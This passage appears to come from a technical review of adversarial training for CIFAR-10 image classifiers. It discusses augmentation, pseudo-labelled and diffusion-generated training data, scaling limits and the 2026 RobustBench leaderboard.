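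Lee and colleagues argue against gradient masking because attacks computed on other networks were less effective than attacks computed on the AVmixup network itself. This rules out the crudest form of masking, but the loss surface could still make PGD partly ineffective. They acknowledge that AVmixup may not withstand types of attack that were not used in training. Combining it with the training method Feature Scatter, which perturbs the images of a batch jointly, gave accuracies of 81.88% under 100 steps of PGD and 69.50% under 100 steps of CW. The 12-point difference between two attacks with the same budget suggests that a stronger attack could lower the accuracy further. Lee and colleagues report no result under AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year.

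AVmixup is also very sensitive to its settings. In one set of trials with the same label factors, accuracy under 10 steps of PGD was 53.19% with $\gamma=2$ but 7.43% with $\gamma=1$. One likely reason is that with $\gamma=1$ the label is completely uncertain at the edge of the budget, so training does not teach the network to recognise the frog there. The main results give 62.67% for the same stated settings as the $\gamma=2$ trial. This 9.5-point difference is larger than AVmixup's advantage under CW, so the size of its benefit remains uncertain.

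### Crops and flips without adversarial training

Even the simplest augmentations can affect robustness more than ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary networks on a "robust dataset" built from CIFAR-10 by the method of Ilyas and colleagues. They changed only the augmentation and tested every network with AutoAttack on the original test set, using an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual size.

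| Augmentation | Unaltered test images | Robust, L2 | Robust, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Flips and crops together raised accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points but raised L2 robust accuracy by 11.3 points, more than doubling it. Crops accounted for most of this gain. Adding flips to crops made almost no difference under the L-infinity budget.

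The networks all trained on the same images, so they had the same robust features available, but how much robustness they acquired depended on how the training program presented those features. Without augmentation, a network can perhaps fit the images through patterns tied to exact pixel positions, which crops disrupt. The ablation also helps to explain why results in the literature conflict. Li, Wang and colleagues note that an earlier study found no robustness in such datasets under L-infinity AutoAttack, but that study used no augmentation.

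This experiment does not measure the effect of crops in adversarial training, where the attack already discourages non-robust features. It also produced only modest robustness, about 20% under L2 and 13% under half the usual L-infinity budget. The results still suggest caution when comparing defences with different augmentation, since crops that hardly change ordinary accuracy could change robust accuracy considerably.

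### Why augmentation could teach more features

In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically how augmentation affects the features a network learns in ordinary training. They use a model from Allen-Zhu and Li in which each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an airplane, and either is enough to recognise the class. Most images show both features, and a few show only one. Images may also contain weaker features of other classes.

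Without augmentation, a three-layer network learns only one feature per class. Small differences in the random initial weights make it learn one feature faster. Once the network can recognise airplanes by their noses, for example, most training images have a low loss, and little gradient remains for learning tails. The network then correctly classifies new images that show both features, but fails on about half of those that show only one.

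Crops, Cutout and colour changes sometimes remove a feature from a training image. If Cutout hides the nose of an airplane, the network must use the tail to fit that image. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that a network trained this way learns both features and classifies nearly all new images correctly, including those with only one of the two.

Mixup works differently in their model because it weakens the features of the correct class and adds features of another. Before mixing, the correct feature has a strength of at least 1 and the others at most 0.4, a lead of 0.6. If mixing lowers the correct feature by $C_2$ and raises the others by $C_3$, the network must respond more strongly to compensate. The proof gives an increase by a factor of at least

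$$\frac{0.6}{0.6-C_2-C_3}$$

With $C_2=0.2$ and $C_3=0.1$, the response doubles. This makes the network more accurate on images with more background noise, which is what "robust" means in this work. CutMix removes and mixes features, so it has the benefits of both.

Li, Pan and colleagues support the theory with ordinary training on CIFAR-100. A VGG-16 network reached a test accuracy of 63.7% without augmentation, 66.9% with Cutout, 67.4% with Mixup, 69.3% with crops and 71.5% with CutMix. Crops combined with Mixup reached 71.4%, which fits the claim that removing and mixing features complement each other. The result for Mixup alone fits less well, because it added 3.7 points on the standard test set, while according to the theorem Mixup does not change accuracy on images from the same distribution as the training images.

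The argument about removed features could also apply to adversarial training. If a class has two robust features, the network may fit most attacked training images using one and learn little of the other. On a new image where the first feature is faint, an attacker can erase it and cause a mistake. A network that has learned both can still use the second. Cutout and CutMix could encourage the network to learn both, provided that the attack does not erase the features they leave behind.

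The argument about mixed features only partly carries over. Doubling a filter's response to a class feature also doubles its response to a perturbation of that feature, so the attacker gains as much as the defender. A stronger response would still help against memorised noise, as it would in Li and Li's patch model.

Li, Pan and colleagues show that, on average, training on Mixup's soft labels is equivalent to keeping the first image's label and drawing $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution that favours that image. This works because cross-entropy on a soft label is the weighted sum of the losses for the separate labels. This part of the theory fails in adversarial training because the perturbation also depends on the label. A single perturbation has to raise the loss for the whole mixture, while separate attacks could raise each label's loss further.

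The robust training results also give the theory only limited support. If a network learned robust features from CutMix that it would not learn from crops, its best checkpoint should have higher robust accuracy than with crops, even without weight averaging, but Rebuffi and colleagues found the two about equal. The network may still have learned additional features with CutMix while others became harder to learn, but robust accuracy alone is not enough to tell this apart from no change in the features.

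## Adding unlabelled and generated images

CutMix and similar augmentations mostly produce images close to the original 50,000. Really new images have helped much more. Researchers first took them from a larger collection of photographs and later from image generators.

### Pseudo-labels for unlabelled photographs

Labelling half a million extra photographs by hand would be expensive, so pseudo-labelling leaves the task to a classifier. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 95% of new images correctly. It has no resistance to attack, but this does not matter here because nobody attacks the images while it labels them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use such a network in three steps:

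1. They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. The classifier assigns a class to each unlabelled image.
3. They train a new network with TRADES on both sets, treating the assigned classes as true labels. A weight sets how much the pseudo-labelled images count.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most images in that collection show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and used its scores to select 50,000 images per class. They left out any image close to a CIFAR-10 test image.

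With these 500,000 photographs, a WideResNet-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 62.5% under a PGD attack tuned against it, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 59.53% for the WideResNet-28-10 and 53.08% for TRADES. The gain is similar under both attacks, at 6 to 7 points. The images do not improve robustness without adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues used them for ordinary training, accuracy on unaltered test images was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero.

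*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proposed the same idea. It tested this by hiding most of CIFAR-10's labels, and also added images from Tiny Images. Its network has a robust accuracy of 56.03% on RobustBench.

The accuracy of the labels seems to matter little. Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true labels on SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled photographs outperformed one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

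The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows why imperfect labels can be enough. In the earlier example with a million numbers per image, a classifier learned from one labelled image was 99.4% accurate but had no robustness. If it labels 25 more images, the average of those 25 gives a robust accuracy of about 98%, nearly the same as with true labels. A wrong label slightly weakens the class pattern in the average, but the noise still averages out. Carmon and colleagues prove that in this model the extra images needed for robustness can all be unlabelled, although the proof requires 72 times as many of them as labelled ones.

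Adding more photographs had diminishing returns. The first 100,000 gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make the trend hard to judge. Robustness still improved noticeably when only half of the added images were relevant to the ten classes.

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available as a source of photographs. Its owners withdrew it because it contained offensive images and derogatory category names.

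### A generator trained only on CIFAR-10

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the photographs with images from generators trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary classifier, also trained only on CIFAR-10, labelled the generated images. The procedure uses no outside data, so it is not obvious why it should help.

The generator adds assumptions about how photographs vary. After training on many frogs and many backgrounds, it can produce a frog in a new pose on a new background. A classifier could in principle learn the same regularities directly from the 50,000 training images, but adversarial training can lower its loss more easily by memorising those images. Each generated frog has its own accidental specks, so memorising the specks in other images does not help the classifier fit it, whereas learning the shape of a frog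 does. The labelling classifier also helps, because 50,000 images are enough to train it to label unperturbed images accurately, and adversarial training can then use those labels.

Gowal and colleagues require added images to be diverse and to complement the training set. These images should come from the same distribution as the photographs without duplicating them. Mixup images don't complement the training set because they are too close to the images already in it.

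"Improving Robustness using Generated Data" also tests a very crude generator to see how little realism is necessary. The generator compresses each photograph to 200 numbers, fits a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 photographs of each class, and draws 100,000 new images per class. These images are blurs of colour, but adding them to training with 80% real images in each batch still raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain is small but more than twice the standard deviation between runs. Every share of real images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, while robust accuracy fell when the share was below 50%.

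They then compared this Gaussian fit with four trained generators, using a million images from each. DDPM is a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images and generates new ones by denoising pure noise step by step. The others are a variational autoencoder (VDVAE) and two generative adversarial networks (BigGAN and StyleGAN2). The middle columns give the share of generated images whose nearest neighbour, measured by a network's internal features, is a training image, a test image or another generated image. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of such features between generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match.

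| Generator | Nearest: training | Nearest: test | Nearest: generated | FID | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

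An ideal generator would have a third in each of the three columns. DDPM comes closest and gives the most robust network, although StyleGAN2 has a better FID. FID cannot detect copying, since a generator that copied the training images would have an almost perfect score.

The best share of real images differs between generators. A larger share makes the batch more realistic but adds less that is new. A network trained only on a million DDPM images reached 58.43%, compared with 54.44% for one trained only on real images and 43.34% for one trained only on BigGAN images.

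The network trained on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images, so its failure on CIFAR-10 was not caused by memorising individual images. It had learned to resist attacks on BigGAN images in general, but this robustness did not carry over because those images are too uniform and too unlike photographs. The network trained on DDPM images had a robust accuracy of about 64% on new DDPM images, only 5.74 percentage points above its CIFAR-10 test result.

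Gowal and colleagues also work out when generated images would be as good as real ones. For a network of unlimited size, three conditions are sufficient:

- The labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces a slightly altered photograph that the labelling classifier gets wrong, since its label would then contradict the correct one.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

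For a network of limited size, the generated images must also occur in realistic proportions, because fitting large numbers of meaningless ones would use too much of its capacity. In practice, the conditions need not hold exactly. The WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% when the labelling classifier had an accuracy of 74.47% instead of the usual 95.68%.

With 100 million DDPM images and a WideResNet-70-16, robust accuracy rose to 66.10%. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 66.56% with the same architecture and 500,000 extra photographs. If the two training methods are otherwise comparable, each extra photograph improved robust accuracy about as much as 200 DDPM images.

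### Fifty million images from a better diffusion model

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept most of the training recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. EDM generates images of a requested class, so they used that class as the label. For sets of up to a million images, they generated 5 million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter larger sets.

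A WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million EDM images reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million DDPM images and five times as many epochs to reach 63.38%. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images gave the best result, 70.69% under AutoAttack and 93.25% on unaltered images. It was the first adversarially trained network to exceed 70% under AutoAttack without photographs from outside CIFAR-10.

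An epoch in these experiments is 50,000 images, however much generated data is added. In the run with 50 million generated images, photographs made up a fifth of each batch. Over 2,000 epochs, training used each photograph about 400 times but each generated image only 1.6 times on average, so memorising a particular generated image could bring almost no benefit.

The next table shows how the amount of generated data affects robust overfitting. All networks are WideResNet-28-10s trained for 400 epochs, and accuracy is measured on test images attacked with AutoAttack.

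| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 or more generated images, test robustness no longer declines late in training, and the best checkpoint comes at the end. Generated images also raise peak robustness, by 9 points with a million images, whereas most other remedies only prevent the decline.

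The small gains beyond a million images do not establish a limit on what more data can do, because a run of 400 epochs uses at most 16 million of the 50 million generated images. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30% by training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

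Generated images also make elaborate augmentation unnecessary. With a million of them, neither CutMix nor IDBH improved on simple crops and flips.

### How the gap narrows

As Wang and colleagues added generated images, robust accuracy rose on the test set and fell on the training set, which the network could no longer fit. Both changes narrowed the robust generalisation gap.

They put the gap without generated images at nearly 60 points at the end of training. This is slightly too high by their own figures, because the network still classified 46.47% of test images correctly under 40 steps of PGD, so the gap could be at most 53.5 points. The training loss was close to zero, so the true gap was probably near that maximum.

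A million generated images raised the final robust test accuracy by 18.2 points under AutoAttack. Early stopping would have provided half of this gain without any new data. The other half is an improvement over the best network trained on the photographs alone. Any further narrowing of the gap between robust training and test accuracy comes from a poorer fit to the training set.

The most robust network on the leaderboard has a robust test accuracy of 73.71%, so the gap between its robust training and test accuracy could not exceed 26.3 points, even if it resisted attack on every training image. Schmidt and colleagues measured a gap of about 50 points in 2018.

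Some of what the network no longer fits may be noise, so poorer fitting is not necessarily a drawback. But it also suggests that network size and training length now limit robustness more than they did. Moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 added 2.2 points of robust accuracy with a million generated images, and 3.5 points with 50 million and longer training. Gowal and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 given 100 million images reached only 58.50%, 7.6 points below the WideResNet-70-16. A small network falls short because it cannot learn all of this data, so adding more images will not help.

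The measured size of such a gap can depend on which training images are used. Four fifths of a typical batch are generated images that the network has seen at most twice, so its accuracy on the batch is close to its accuracy on new generated images. This could hide memorisation of the original photographs, which the network has seen hundreds of times each. Measuring robustness separately on the 50,000 photographs would show whether the network still resists attack on them much better than on the test images.

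### How much image quality matters

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing how many steps EDM takes to remove noise. They also compared images generated for a requested class with images generated without a class and then labelled by a classifier. They trained each network on a million images.

| Generation | Steps | FID | Robust test accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested class | 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
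| Requested class | 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| Requested class | 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| No requested class | 5 | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| No requested class | 10 | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| No requested class | 20 | 1.96 | 62.45% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower FID leads to higher robustness. This holds within each half of the table, where most of the gain comes from avoiding very poor images, though even the poorest were better than none. But images made in 10 steps for a requested class gave a more robust network than images made in 20 steps without a class, despite having a worse FID. The accuracy of the labels or the mix of images within each class may explain the difference.

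Researchers also disagree somewhat about what makes good images useful. Wang and colleagues believe that EDM's output includes images that are hard to classify under attack, and that these make the network more robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and doubt that quality is the main reason they help. They measured how many independent directions in its internal features a network needs to keep 99% of its ordinary accuracy. A network adversarially trained on photographs alone needed 14, and adding generated images reduced this to 11. Generated images may therefore help by making the network rely on a few patterns that generalise well. However, the difference is small, and filtering the million-image set would itself favour easy images.

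### The scaling law and the plateau near 90%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how far this approach can improve robustness. They used a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a result from the resources used. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), they trained WideResNets of different sizes on large generated data sets and attacked them with AutoAttack and 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy rose with the size of both the network and the data set, but the fitted curve levelled off near 90%.

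The law also includes image quality. A network trained on better images needs less computation to reach a given robustness. Poor images limit how much a larger network or data set can improve robustness.

The best network from this work, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, scores 73.71% on RobustBench, 16.3 points below the predicted plateau. Wang and colleagues' network scored 70.69%, 19.3 points below it. Six times as many images and a larger network thus closed about a sixth of the gap. If every further sixfold increase did the same, halving the remaining gap would take about four of them, or almost 400 billion images. This is only a rough extrapolation from two networks.

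The plateau is below 100% partly because some attacked images also fool people. Zimmerli and colleagues call these images invalid because the attack has changed what they appear to show. A shift of 8 brightness levels at every pixel may be enough to make a blurred 32 × 32 photograph of a cat look like a dog, in which case a network that classifies it as a dog has not made an error worth correcting.

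This is consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are at least 54 levels apart. A person may see a dog in the attacked cat image even though it is not a copy of any dog in the data set. The usual justification for the budget of 8/255, that the true class never changes within it, is therefore only approximately correct.

The plateau is predicted from networks that have robust accuracies well below it, belong to one family and were trained in much the same way. A different architecture or a better use of the generator could follow another curve. Scaling works differently for other kinds of attack. Across 36 models tested on ImageNet, Zimmerli and colleagues found that ten times more training data lowered the success rate of their attacks by 3.2 points, while a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4. Those attacks include masks and style changes that aren't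 limited to a small budget, so the results are not evidence about CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Learning from the diffusion model's internal features

A diffusion model must recognise the main content of a noisy image to clean it up, so its internal activations may be useful for classification. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues used these activations as well as the generated images. For each training image $x$, they add a little noise and record the activations $r(x)$ in the middle of a frozen diffusion model. They then train the classifier so that its own activations $h(x+\delta)$ on the attacked image point in a similar direction:

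$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\; r(x)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, and $g$ is a small extra network that maps between the two sets of activations. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.2. After training they discard $g$ and the diffusion model, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

The method gives the classifier a target that attacks on the image do not change. The diffusion model is the same one that produced the generated images, and it too was trained only on CIFAR-10. The table compares networks with and without this alignment under AutoAttack at 8/255. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

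| Generated images | Network | Unaltered, without | Unaltered, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 92.21% | 93.26% | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

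Alignment improves both accuracies in every row. For the WideResNets, the gain in robust accuracy shrinks from 2.4 points without generated images to 0.6 points with 20 million, which suggests that the images already provide much of the information in the activations. Generated images also help more than alignment does. Alignment alone brings a WideResNet-34-10 to 57.71%, while a million generated images bring the smaller WideResNet-28-10 to 63.35%.

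A control experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the idea that the diffusion model's training matters. They trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them, and used its activations as the target. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than without any alignment.

The diffusion model's activations help adversarial training but do not replace it. A simple classifier built on them resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it was not competitive at the usual perturbation budget.

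### The leaderboard in 2026

These were the first five entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard on 2 April 2026, for the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy measured under any known attack.

| Rank | Network | Generated images | Unaltered test images | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60% | 73.10% |
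| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The second entry adds the MeanSparse operator to the first. Croce and colleagues maintain a list of downloadable networks, which had the same top five on 22 May 2026.

The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, so it may not include the most robust network now available. It also lacks Huang and colleagues' network, whose robust accuracy of 72.03% would rank third. That is 1.7 points below the leader, but their network trained on a sixth as many generated images and is more accurate than the leader on unaltered images.
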